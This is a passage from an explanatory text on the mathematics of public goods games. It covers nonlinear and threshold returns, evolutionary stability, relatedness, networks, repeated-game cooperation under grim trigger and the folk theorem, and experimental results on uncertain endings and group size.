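A mixed state is stable if g(x) changes from positive to negative there, because contributors do better when there are slightly fewer of them and worse when there are slightly more. If g(x) changes from negative to positive, the state is a tipping point, and a population on either side moves away from it.

### Constant, diminishing and rising returns

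Suppose contributing costs 20 tokens, and each of four players receives 60 tokens from the good if all of them contribute. With constant returns, each contribution gives every player 15 tokens, including the contributor. Contributing therefore always leaves a player 5 tokens worse off than free riding, so only universal free riding is stable.

Now suppose that returns diminish, so that the first contributor adds 32 tokens to everyone's payoff and the next three add 16, 8 and 4. The gains are 12, −4, −12 and −16. They start positive, end negative and change sign once, so neither uniform state is stable and the population settles into a mixture. The average gain is

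g(x) = 32(1 − x/2)³ − 20

which is zero when x is 0.29. With 29 per cent contributing, players end with 44 tokens on average, compared with 20 if nobody contributes and 60 if everyone does.

Contributors survive in this population even though a free rider always earns 20 tokens more than a contributor in the same group. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) describes this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the population as a whole. When contributors are very rare, almost every contributor is the only one in their group and earns 32 tokens. The free riders in those groups earn 52, but most free riders are in groups without a contributor and earn 20.

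If the same four amounts come in the opposite order, returns rise and the gains are −16, −12, −4 and 12. Full contribution and universal free riding are now both stable, with a tipping point at 71 per cent contributors. A population above that point moves to full contribution, and one below it moves to universal free riding. The tipping point that Papamichalis and colleagues report for Honduran villages can't arise from the money payoffs in this way, because the villagers played a linear game. If it is real, it must come from how they responded to one another.

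With diminishing returns, there is a stable mixture of contributors and free riders if the cost of contributing lies between the last increment and the first, here 4 and 32 tokens. At a higher cost nobody contributes in the stable state, and at a lower cost everyone does. With rising returns, the last increment is larger than the first, and if the cost lies between them, it is stable for everyone to contribute and also stable for nobody to.

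Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, write these conditions in terms of the multiplication factor. Let r be the factor for a lone contributor in a group of size N, and suppose each further contributor adds w times as much as the one before. Universal free riding is stable if r is below N, and universal contribution is stable if r is above N/w^(N − 1). In a group of four with w = 2, the second condition is met when r is above 0.5. Full contribution can therefore be stable even when a lone contribution returns less to the whole group than the contributor put in.

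### Thresholds

In the game where three of five players must pay 20 tokens for everyone to receive 100, a player's gains from paying when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others pay are −20, −20, 80, −20 and −20. The sign changes twice, so there may be two mixed states or none. By the pivotal condition from the one-shot game, g(x) is zero at x = 0.24 and x = 0.76. The first is a tipping point and the second is stable. A population in which 30 per cent pay will therefore rise to 76 per cent, while one that starts at 20 per cent will end with nobody paying.

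If paying costs more than 37.5 tokens, there are no mixed states, as in the one-shot game, and only universal free riding is stable. Peña and colleagues show that every threshold between two and N − 1 contributors gives this pattern, with mixed states that disappear above a critical cost. Smooth S-shaped benefit curves can also produce it.

If players get their tokens back when the project fails, the gains become 0, 0, 80, −20 and −20. It is still a one-shot equilibrium for nobody to pay, but this state is no longer stable, because the first non-zero gain is positive. A rare payer loses nothing in a failed group and occasionally completes a team. Payment would spread very slowly from near zero, however, because if 1 per cent of the population pays, the chance that exactly two of four others pay is only about 0.06 per cent.

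The table compares the pure equilibria of a single game with the stable states of a population. Contributing costs 20 tokens in every row, and the last column gives the range of costs that produce the same kind of stable state.

| Benefit curve | Gain when 0, 1, 2… others contribute | Contributors in pure one-shot equilibria | Stable share of contributors | Range of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, four players | −5, −5, −5, −5 | None | 0% | Above 15 |
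| Diminishing, four players | 12, −4, −12, −16 | One | 29% | 4 to 32 |
| Rising, four players | −16, −12, −4, 12 | None or all | 0% or 100% (tipping point 71%) | 4 to 32 |
| One of five needed, benefit 100 | 80, −20, −20, −20, −20 | One | 33% | Below 100 |
| Three of five needed, benefit 100 | −20, −20, 80, −20, −20 | None or three | 0% or 76% (tipping point 24%) | Below 37.5 |
| Three of five needed, with refunds | 0, 0, 80, −20, −20 | None, one or three | 77% | Below 100 |
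| All four needed, benefit 32 | −20, −20, −20, 12 | None or all | 0% or 100% (tipping point 85.5%) | Below 32 |

An equilibrium in which exactly three members contribute has no counterpart in the population, because the members of a random group cannot agree on which three will contribute.

### Returns that vary with the number of contributors

Curved returns do not always end the dominance of free riding. Hauert and McAvoy let the multiplication factor change in a straight line from r₁, when one member contributes, to r_N, when all do. Universal free riding is then stable if r₁ is below N, and universal contribution is stable if 2r_N − r₁ is above N. The last contributor adds 2r_N − r₁ to the group's total return per unit, because this contribution also changes the factor for everyone else's. If there is a mixed state, it is at

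x* = (N − r₁) / (2(r_N − r₁))

In groups of eight, suppose the average of r₁ and r_N is 5. If the factor rises from 4.5 to 5.5, free riding is still dominant. If it rises from 3 to 7, full contribution becomes stable too, with a tipping point at 62.5 per cent. A stable mixture requires r₁ to be above 8, so that a lone contributor makes a profit. If the factor falls from 9 to 1, 6 per cent contribute in the stable mixture. If the average stays at 5, larger groups have fewer contributors in the stable mixture and need a higher share of contributors to reach full contribution.

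Returns may also depend on how the population has behaved. *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a game in which widespread contribution makes diminishing returns more likely, because resources are limited, and widespread free riding makes rising returns more likely. The population can then settle into a mix of contributors and free riders, settle into only one of the two, or cycle indefinitely as contributions and returns change in response to each other.

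### Finite populations

The replicator equation leaves out chance. In a finite population of Z people, a rare strategy can take over by luck and a common one can disappear. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a population whose members occasionally compare payoffs with another member chosen at random and are more likely to copy someone who earns more. They assume weak selection, meaning payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy. They also assume people very rarely switch strategy at random, so each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The population therefore spends almost all its time in one of the two states in which everyone uses the same strategy.

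Over the long run, contributors make up more than half the population on average if

r(N) > N(Z − 1) / (Z − N)

where r(N) is the multiplication factor when everyone in the group contributes. For groups of 5 in a population of 100, the factor must exceed 5 × 99/95, or about 5.2. The returns at lower levels of contribution have no effect. With the selection strength Wang and colleagues use in their simulations, contributors average about 58 per cent of the population if r(N) is 7 and 40 per cent if it is 3. Simulations with a straight-line, an exponential and a step-shaped factor agree with the formula.

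A more general condition from Gokhale and Traulsen helps explain why only the return to full contribution matters. In a large population, a single contributor is more likely to take over from free riders than a single free rider is to take over from contributors if the sum of all the gains is positive. Gains at every stage count because a takeover passes through every share of contributors, from none to all or from all to none. The benefit increments add up to the benefit of full contribution, whatever their order, so when contributing always costs the same, the sum of the gains is that benefit minus N times the cost.

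With a full benefit of 60 tokens, the constant, diminishing and rising curves all give a sum of 60 − 4 × 20 = −20. Contributors therefore have the same average abundance under all three curves, below one half, even though their stable share is zero under the first, 29 per cent under the second and either zero or 100 per cent under the third. These results differ because stability describes where a population goes from a given starting point, while average abundance depends on how often chance moves it from one uniform state to the other over a very long time. With rising returns, full contribution can withstand a few free riders, but the tipping point of 71 per cent is closer to full contribution than to universal free riding, so chance is more likely to move the population from full contribution to universal free riding than the reverse.

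Average abundance is less informative when payoffs strongly affect copying. Hauert and McAvoy find that takeovers can then be astronomically slow in a population with a stable mixture. The population stays mixed even when random switches are rare, so the stable share describes it better.

For their straight-line factor g(x) with rising returns, Hauert and McAvoy find that a single contributor in a large population is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone if the tipping point is below one third. This "one-third rule" was already known for two-player games. Gokhale and Traulsen had shown that it does not generally hold for larger groups, but it holds here because g(x) is a straight line.

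Copying can even eliminate contributions that are individually profitable. Suppose the population is a single group of four, and each token contributed returns 1.2 tokens to every player. Contributing is dominant for a selfish player. If three players give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing, the three end with 72 and the fourth with 92, although the fourth would have had 96 by contributing. The contributors see that the free rider has 20 tokens more, so copying leads them towards universal free riding and 20 tokens each. Hauert and McAvoy prove that copying favours free riding whenever the whole population forms a single group, because no free riders are in groups without contributors, which would lower their average payoff.

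### Relatives

Contributors can spread in the linear game if they are more likely than free riders to have other contributors in their group. Relatives often share the same genes for contributing, for example. Let R be relatedness, here the difference between a contributor's chance and a free rider's chance that any given group member contributes. A contributor then has R(N − 1) more contributors among the other members, on average, than a free rider has. Each of them brings m for every token given, while contributing costs 1 − m per token, so contribution spreads if

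m × R × (N − 1) > 1 − m

This is the same as R > κ, where κ is the cost ratio of the linear game. In the four-player example, κ is 0.5, so full siblings, whose relatedness is 0.5 in species like ours, would just break even. In a group of ten with the same m, κ is 0.17, so half-siblings (0.25) would contribute but first cousins (0.125) would not.

Under Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964, natural selection favours helping if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper (Allen 2025, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*). *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* gives the same condition for microbes that secrete a molecule their neighbours can use. It assumes that all offspring leave home and compete across the whole population. If relatives stay and compete with one another for space, the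 advantage of helping them shrinks and can vanish.

Relatedness also changes the outcome when returns are curved. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014) show in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* that a game among relatives has the same stable states as a game among unrelated players with the cost divided by 1 + R(N − 1). In their model, each individual contributes with some probability, natural selection changes this probability in small steps, and R accounts for competition between relatives.

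With an adjusted R of 0.5 in a group of four, the effective cost falls from 20 tokens to 8. The stable probability of contributing then rises from 0.29 to 0.74 for the diminishing curve, and the tipping point falls from 0.71 to 0.26 for the rising curve. Relatives therefore contribute more, but the kind of outcome still depends on the benefit curve.

One method follows small genetic changes, but other nonlinear cases may need more complicated rules. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) derives a family of rules for the different ways an individual's reproductive success can depend on others' behaviour. The simpler rules are special cases of the more general ones.

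### Networks and communities

Contributors can also cluster without being related, because people tend to copy those around them. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, study large networks in which each person belongs to q groups. At each step, one person copies a neighbour and is slightly more likely to choose one with a high payoff. For linear games in groups of two or three, a lone contributor has a better chance of taking over than luck alone would give if

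r > Nq / (q + 1)

In groups of three, r must exceed 3 in a population that mixes at random but only 2 if each person belongs to two groups. The condition is equivalent to κ < 1/(q(N − 1)), where q(N − 1) is the number of neighbours each person has when no two people share more than one group. Clustering has the same effect as a relatedness of one divided by the number of neighbours, which is 0.25 for a person with four. The advantage disappears as people join more groups, because contributors then make up a smaller share of each contributor's neighbours.

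Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, model people who rarely leave their home community. In their model, the number and size of the communities affect how easily cooperation spreads, but the connections between them do not. Contributions to public goods spread most easily when there are many small communities, but larger communities tend to favour cooperation in a game about sharing an existing resource.

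Most people belong to groups of several sizes, and the benefit curve may differ between them. Llabrés and colleagues study a population that plays some games in pairs and others in groups of three. If returns diminish in both games or rise in both, the possible outcomes are the same as with a single group size. But if returns diminish in pairs and rise in threes, full contribution and a mixture of contributors and free riders can both be stable. They also find that contributors do better in networks where a few people belong to far more groups than the rest.

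### Continuous contributions

Many contributors can also choose how much to give. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) models contributions on a network that change in small steps between zero and a maximum. Each person plays in a game with all their neighbours and in the games those neighbours organise.

With constant returns, intermediate contributions rise to the maximum if r exceeds N²/(N + 2) and otherwise fall to zero. In groups of five, this threshold is about 3.6, compared with 5 in a large population that mixes at random.

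With diminishing returns, contributions can settle at an intermediate level. In one example with groups of five, everyone ends up giving 53 per cent of the maximum. In the four-player example, by contrast, 29 per cent of people contribute fully and the rest give nothing.

For S-shaped benefits, the outcome depends on where the steep part of the curve lies. If a small total is enough to reach it, contributions can settle at an intermediate level from any starting point. If it takes a moderate total, there can also be a tipping point below which contributions fall to zero. If it takes nearly everyone's full contribution, there may be only a tipping point, with contributions falling to zero below it and rising to the maximum above it. Earlier simulations on a square grid, in *Impact of generalized benefit functions on the evolution of cooperation* (Chen, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2012), gave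 the highest contributions at intermediate thresholds. With a low threshold, people who gave little still received most of the benefit, and with a high one, even generous groups received less than they contributed.

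## Repetition and discounting with observed actions

In the basic evolutionary model, nobody responds to what others have done. When the same people play repeatedly and see one another's contributions, they can stop giving as soon as someone free rides. This threat can make giving profitable even for selfish players if their discount factor δ (the weight they give the next round's payoff relative to this round's) is high enough.

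### Grim trigger

The simplest threat is grim trigger, the strategy of contributing until someone fails to, then never contributing again. Suppose all four players in the 20-token example use it and contribute all their tokens. Each earns 32 tokens per round. A player who keeps everything earns 44 in that round but only 20 in every later one, because the others stop contributing. The free rider gains 12 tokens now but loses 12 in each later round, and those losses have a present value of 12δ/(1 − δ). They are at least as large as the gain if δ is at least 0.5.

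In any linear game, a player who withholds g tokens gains (1 − m)g at once and loses (mN − 1)g in each later round. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if

(mN − 1)g × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − m)g

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(N − 1)) = κ

The cost ratio κ, the threshold for altruism and relatedness in a single round, is thus also the threshold for patience. Because g cancels out, the threshold is the same whether everyone gives one token or twenty.

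The threat is credible because once everyone expects no more contributions, each player does best by keeping every token. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which players would want to carry out their threats and promises after any history of play. After a breach, however, all four players would gain by agreeing to forgive it and start again. Climate treaties face the same difficulty.

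No punishment in this game is harsher than grim trigger, because a player who keeps everything earns at least 20 tokens per round whatever the others do, and grim trigger holds a free rider to exactly that. If δ is below 0.5, the players contribute nothing in any equilibrium. Each token contributed lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6, and no player will give up more than they gain from future cooperation. If G is the largest total the group ever contributes in a round, the four players together give up 0.6G in that round and gain at most 0.6G × δ/(1 − δ) from future cooperation. When δ is below 0.5, this gain is smaller than the loss unless G is zero.

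Shorter punishments require more patience. If the players stop giving for three rounds after a breach and then resume, δ must be at least 0.54, and if they stop for two rounds, at least 0.62. One round is never enough, because 12 tokens lost in the next round are worth less than 12 gained now. Shorter punishments have no advantage when everyone sees contributions exactly, but they can help when players sometimes misread them.

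Three of the four players can also cooperate while the fourth never gives. Each of the three then earns 24 tokens per round, and the fourth earns 44. A contributor who stopped would earn 36 once and 20 afterwards, gaining 12 now and losing 4 in each later round. The three therefore keep giving if δ is at least 0.75. Two players cannot do the same, since together they get back only 0.8 tokens for each token they give.

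The threshold is κ, so it depends on group size in the same way. If the multiplication factor r stays at 1.6, larger groups need more patience, but players with a δ of 0.625 or more can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. If m stays at 0.4, larger groups need less patience, because a free rider loses contributions from more players.

### Diminishing returns

Impatient players can achieve more when returns diminish. In the square-root game, four players have 500 tokens each, and each player gets 20√G from total contributions of G tokens. Giving 25 tokens each is a one-shot equilibrium in which each player earns 675. The table shows how patient players must be to sustain larger contributions if they all return to giving 25 after a breach.

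| Contribution per player | Payoff if all comply | Highest payoff from a breach | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 677.96 | 678 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 689.1 | 690 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 800 | 846.4 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 865.7 | 989.9 | 0.39 |
| 400 (efficient) | 900 | 1,192.8 | 0.57 |

Some improvement on the one-shot equilibrium is possible at any positive δ. In that equilibrium, each player's contribution maximizes their own payoff, so a small change in it lowers that payoff very little. If everyone gives x more tokens, each player benefits by about 3x, while the gain from a breach is about 0.04x², which is negligible by comparison when x is small enough. In the linear game, by contrast, players contribute nothing in the one-shot equilibrium, and even the first token lowers its giver's payoff by 0.6.

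The other three players can punish a free rider more harshly by giving nothing, rather than returning to 25 tokens each. The free rider then provides all 100 tokens and earns 600 instead of 675. This is another one-shot equilibrium, so the threat is credible. The harsher punishment reduces the lowest δ that sustains efficient contributions from 0.57 to 0.49.

Compulsory minimum contributions can make voluntary cooperation harder. Suppose the law requires each player to give at least 100 tokens. A free rider then saves less, but the punishment is also milder, because everyone still earns 800 after cooperation breaks down. This minimum raises the lowest δ that supports efficient contributions from 0.57 to 0.69. In *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game*, İriş (2025) used numerical calculations with a logarithmic benefit curve and found that the milder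 punishment always outweighed the smaller temptation. In the linear game the two effects cancel, and the threshold remains κ.

### The folk theorem

Full contribution is only one of many outcomes that patient players can sustain. James Friedman proved in 1971 that they can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs in which every player earns more than in a one-shot equilibrium. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this, under a mild technical condition, to payoffs above each player's minmax value. This value is the most a player can earn when the others try to keep that payoff as low as possible. Economists call such results folk theorems. In the token game, the one-shot payoff and the minmax value are both 20, so both theorems cover the same payoffs. In the square-root game, the minmax value is 600.

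The folk theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will occur. With a δ of 0.9, the four players in the token game could all give everything and earn 32 each, or all give half and earn 26. They could also take turns free riding, which earns each of them 29 per round on average, or let one player free ride forever. Giving nothing remains an equilibrium at every δ, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, even among patient people.

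### Large groups and unequal patience

Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, examined whether cooperation can be sustained in very large groups. If the total provided stays fixed and a kept token always has the same value, the required δ falls to zero as the group grows. In the square-root game with a total of 1,600 tokens, it falls from 0.57 for four players to 0.21 for ten and 0.05 for forty. In a larger group, each member contributes fewer tokens and so gains less by withholding them, but would still lose most of the good's benefit if cooperation broke down.

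A larger group may also want more of the good. If it aims for the efficient total of 100N² tokens, and its members have enough tokens, the required δ falls only towards 0.5. Pecorino likewise found that some discount factors still support cooperation as the group grows without limit, provided it adjusts its target optimally. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) point out in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* that these results assume players observe contributions perfectly and can always give. Both assumptions are harder to meet in a group of a thousand than in a group of four.

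Players may also differ in patience. If everyone gives a constant amount and a breach ends cooperation, a selfish player i in the linear game is willing to give up to

gᵢ = (δᵢ/κ) × the average contribution of the others

In the four-player example, where κ is 0.5, someone with a δ of 0.4 will contribute up to 16 tokens if the others give 20 each. When two players have a δ of 0.84 and the other two have 0.2, the average of 0.52 would be enough for full contribution if all four were equally patient, but this group cannot sustain any constant contributions. The impatient players give so little that the patient ones have too little to lose, and when the patient players reduce their contributions, the impatient ones give even less.

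Haag and Lagunoff (2003) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*. In their model, greater differences in patience lower the highest average level of cooperation that a group can sustain, even if average patience stays the same. Group size has no effect when everyone is equally patient, but larger groups can sustain a higher average when patience differs. For example, suppose six players have a δ of 0.84 and six have 0.2, and κ is still 0.5. The patient players can now give all 20 tokens each and the impatient ones 5.3. Five of a patient player's eleven companions are patient here, compared with one of three in the group of four.

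Haag and Lagunoff consider only equilibria in which each person's contribution stays the same in every round. They note that changing payoffs over time could benefit everyone, because impatient players could receive their rewards early while patient ones wait.

### A known last round

Selfish players who know which round of a linear game is the last never contribute, because the reasoning that applies to the last round extends back to the first. This argument requires the one-shot game to have only one equilibrium. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that players can cooperate even when they know which round is the last if the one-shot game has several equilibria, because they can then reward or punish one another by choosing among them.

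For example, suppose the four players in the square-root game know there will be 20 rounds and do not discount the future. They plan to give 400 tokens each in the first 16 rounds and 25 each in the last four. If anyone breaks the plan, the others stop giving and leave that player to provide all 100 tokens in every remaining round. A player who breaks the plan in round 16 gains 293 tokens but then loses 75 in each of the last four rounds, or 300 in total. A player who breaks it earlier loses even more, so nobody gains by doing so.

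This reasoning can apply to linear games if people care slightly about something besides money. *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good* (Klumpp, 2010) adds a small benefit that players get from giving when others give too. The one-shot game then has a second equilibrium with small contributions. In a long game, players can sustain large contributions by threatening to switch to the equilibrium in which nobody gives. Contributions fall near the end, when too few rounds remain to punish effectively, and they can rise again if the experimenter announces a new set of rounds.

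Klumpp's model therefore accounts for both the decline and the restart effect in linear experiments without assuming that players learn. It is less convincing for experiments where groups change after every round, because a free rider's next group cannot carry out the punishment. Klumpp shows that contributions can persist even with changing groups if players accept payoffs slightly below the best available.

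Another solution is to give players something to lose at the end of the game. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme in which players may deposit money with a neutral intermediary after each round. The intermediary returns the money when the game ends, except to the first player who failed to contribute or pay a deposit. After any breach, the players go back to the one-shot equilibrium.

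In the token game, each player must have at least 12 tokens on deposit before the last round, since that is what a free rider gains in it. If all 12 were due after the second-last round, a player could free ride in that round and then skip the deposit. With a δ of 0.9, each player could instead deposit 2.4 tokens after the third-last round and 9.6 after the second-last. A player who keeps everything in the second-last round then gains 12 tokens and avoids depositing 9.6, a total of 21.6. That player forfeits the refund of 12 and the 12 tokens that cooperation would add in the last round, and these 24 tokens, discounted by one round, are also worth 21.6. Waiting for the refund costs each player about 1.3 tokens.

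The players pay these deposits voluntarily, but the intermediary must observe every contribution, keep the money safe and follow the refund rule. The players must also be patient enough to cooperate in an infinitely repeated game, since the deposits only replace the future rounds that are missing near the end. Salizzoni and colleagues also consider a milder punishment for public goods games, under which some players keep contributing after a breach. This preserves part of the good but requires larger deposits, because the free rider continues to benefit.

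### Experiments with an uncertain end

Experimenters can imitate an endless game by deciding at random after each round whether to continue. The probability of another round then serves as the discount factor. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, compared this method with games of known length. They divided 180 students into fixed groups of four and gave each student five tokens per round. A kept token was worth $1, and m was 0.5, so κ was one third. Some groups knew they would play six rounds, and others eleven. For the rest, the experimenters rolled a die after each round and stopped if it showed a six, so δ was 5/6, well above κ.

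| Ending | Average contribution, all rounds | Round 6 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, after round 6 | 2.26 | 1.08 | – |
| Known, after round 11 | 1.88 | 2.07 | 0.48 |
| Random | 2.72 | 2.20 | 2.67 |

Contributions did not differ significantly between the three conditions in the first five rounds. In round 6, students who knew it was the last round gave about half as much as those who expected five more, although both groups had the same experience of the game. Learning cannot explain this difference, so at least part of the usual decline must be a response to the approaching end.

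Only three of the 15 groups with a random ending reached round 11, so their average in that round is imprecise. Those three groups do not seem to have been unusually generous, since groups that played at least seven rounds had given slightly less in the first three rounds than groups that stopped earlier. Students with a random ending gave only about half their tokens, even though full contribution was an equilibrium.

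Two earlier comparisons found a smaller effect. In a 2014 experiment by Tan and Wei, groups of five played either exactly ten rounds or a game with a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Average contributions did not differ significantly, but they dropped sharply in the late rounds when the students knew which round was the last. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, had people play 15 games in groups of two or four, with either exactly five rounds or an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. According to Anderson and colleagues, this study also found no significant effect overall, although groups of four gave more on average when the ending was random. All three experiments point to more cooperation late in the game when the end is uncertain, but the evidence for a higher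 average over the whole game is weaker.

### Projects that build up over time

Some contributions last, as when donors pay for a new hospital building that remains even if nobody gives again. Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews showed in 2000 that patient donors can complete, or nearly complete, such a project by giving gradually, even when they would give nothing in a single round.

Suppose the four players have 20 tokens each for the whole project instead of 20 per round, and each token given is worth 0.4 to every player. If they all plan to give everything at once, each can gain 12 tokens by keeping their own, because there are no later contributions to lose. If they give in instalments, a player who skips one loses the benefit of all the others' later instalments. The plan works if each instalment is at least κ/δ times the one before. With a δ of 0.9, they can each give 8.9 tokens, then 4.9,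 2.7, 1.5 and so on, which adds up to about 18 tokens each after four rounds.

The players never quite finish, because a selfish player would refuse to contribute a final instalment. A benefit that arrives only on completion solves this problem. If each player gets a bonus worth 3 tokens once the project has all 80 tokens, they can finish in three rounds by giving 6, 9 and 5 tokens each. A player who withholds the last 5 saves 5 × 0.6 = 3 tokens but loses the bonus, so withholding gains nothing.

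### Strategic uncertainty

Patient players may still fail to cooperate because of strategic uncertainty, the same doubt about others that undermines weakest-link goods. Suppose each player in the four-player token game either uses grim trigger or never gives, and expects each of the others to choose grim trigger with probability p, independently. Starting with grim trigger costs 12 tokens in the first round whatever the others do. It pays off only if all three of them also use it, in which case the player earns 12 tokens more in every later round. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if

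p³ × 12δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12

With a δ of 0.9, a player needs to think each of the others is at least 48 per cent likely to cooperate. This minimum rises to 69 per cent with a δ of 0.75 and to 100 per cent with a δ of 0.5. A common test, based on risk dominance, sets this probability, p, at one half, which requires a δ of 0.89, although full contribution is already an equilibrium at 0.5.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, extend this test to any number of players. When κ is 0.5, the required δ rises from 0.67 for a pair to 0.89 for four players and 0.996 for nine, because larger groups are more likely to include someone who refuses to cooperate. Strategic uncertainty can therefore make large groups fail to cooperate even when the equilibrium threshold does not change.

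They tested this prediction with students in Düsseldorf, who played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Each game lasted a minute on average and ended at a random time. The students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and could see what share of their group was cooperating. In one version, each player earned at a rate of 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if nobody did. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These payoffs did not depend on the size of the group, so the equilibrium threshold was 0.5 in every group. A second version lowered the lone cooperator's payoff to 2, and a third raised the lone defector's to 22.

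Averaged over the three versions, cooperation fell steadily from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as they played more games, but larger groups did not, and their members almost never all cooperated at once. Lowering the lone cooperator's payoff also reduced cooperation, even though the equilibrium threshold stayed at 0.5. This is further evidence that people worry about being the only one to contribute.

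The theory predicted the direction of these effects better than their size. The computer updated the game every tenth of a second, and the chance of continuing from one update to the next was 0.9983. This is above the stricter threshold for every group, so by the risk-dominance test even groups of nine should have cooperated. But people need longer than a tenth of a second to react, so a defector could profit for longer than the calculation assumes.

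Cooperation was much lower still in further sessions that let the students choose any level between zero and full, instead of only those two. In principle, they could have started with a small contribution and increased it as others responded, but few were willing to go first.

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, varied group size and the cost of cooperating. Each game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and players earned the full benefit only if all the others cooperated. The costs were chosen so that two players with a cost of $9 needed the same confidence in each other as four players with a cost of $1, and four players at $9 needed the same confidence as ten at $1. The table gives the results from the last five of 20 games.

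| Players | Cost of cooperating | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

When cooperating cost $9, doubling the group from two to four almost eliminated cooperation. The confidence a player needs predicted cooperation fairly well in later rounds, particularly in the first two rows of the table, but poorly in the first round. When cooperating cost only $1, many more people tried it than the theory predicts.

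In another version with four players, only two had to cooperate for the group to succeed. People cooperated less than they did in pairs where both had to cooperate, even though the task was easier, because they also had to settle which two would free ride.

Communication removed much of the uncertainty. When groups of four with a cost of $9 could chat before each game, cooperation rose to 95 per cent in the first round and was 80 per cent in later rounds. The effect of the chat disappeared when Boczoń and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 50 per cent, exactly the equilibrium threshold for that game.

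## Repetition with errors and large groups

The thresholds for grim trigger assume that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose that a player who means to give forgets 1 per cent of the time, and that the others cannot tell a mistake from free riding. In a group of four, everyone gives as intended in 96 per cent of rounds, so grim trigger ends cooperation after about 25 rounds on average. In a group of 100, this falls to 37 per cent, and cooperation usually ends within two rounds.

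Mistakes affect incentives in the same way as impatience. If q is the chance that the whole group gives as intended, cooperation survives each round with probability q at best, and in the linear game grim trigger makes giving worthwhile if

δ × q ≥ κ

In the four-player example, this raises the lowest δ only from 0.50 to 0.52. In a group of 100 with the multiplication factor r still at 1.6, κ is 0.62 and q is 0.37, so no δ is high enough. The same is true of every group with more than 48 members.

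Small groups can limit the damage from mistakes by forgiving sooner. With a δ of 0.9, full contribution is worth 320 tokens to each of the four players if nobody makes mistakes. With mistakes, grim trigger reduces this to 288 tokens. If the players stop contributing for only two rounds after each failure, each can expect 311 tokens.

### How much information a group needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, ask how much a group has to learn about its members' actions to sustain cooperation. In their model, each player's choice leads to an individual outcome with some random error, and the errors are independent across players. The players see a public signal that depends only on these outcomes, such as a list of who gave, the total contribution or a yes or no.

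Without errors, a yes-or-no signal of whether everyone gave is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size. With errors, someone in a large group has probably failed to give by mistake, so one member's free riding barely changes the signal.

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information in the signal by its channel capacity, C. This is the largest average reduction in uncertainty about the players' outcomes that seeing the signal can give. If 100 players each give or don't, a yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most 1 bit, a count of the givers at most 6.7 bits, and a full list of who gave 100 bits.

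They prove that cooperation is impossible when the discount rate, 1 − δ, is much larger than the information per player, C/N. The argument has three steps:

1. A player's choice affects the signal only through that player's own outcome. A choice with a large effect on the signal would therefore make the signal informative about that outcome.
2. Because the errors are independent, the amounts of information about each separate player add up to at most C. The average player's influence on the signal is therefore limited by C/N.
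3. The others can reward or punish a player only in response to the signal, so a player with little influence on it has little reason to give.

The formula limits how much players can give up by cooperating. As a share of the range of possible payoffs, the average amount that a player could gain in a round by choosing selfishly is at most

(√2 × (1 − 2π)/π) × √(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N)

where π is the smallest probability of any individual outcome, such as an error, and one bit counts as 0.69 units of C. If the signal has a fixed number of possible values, 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to the group. This is the average number of rounds if δ reflects only the chance that the game continues.

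The formula is too loose to rule out much in groups of ordinary size. With r = 1.6, δ = 0.9 and a yes-or-no signal, it excludes full contribution only above about 810,000 players if errors occur 1 per cent of the time, and above about 5,400 if they occur 10 per cent of the time. It is more useful for showing how the need for information grows with group size. It assumes that the range of payoffs stays bounded as the group grows, which is true when r is fixed but not when m is fixed.

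The result depends on the amount of information, not on who holds it, so it still applies if only a mediator sees the signal and then advises each player privately. But the formula concerns an average, so a few players can have much stronger incentives than the rest. For example, if one firm supplies a good to thousands of customers, a simple report on that firm may be enough to keep it honest.

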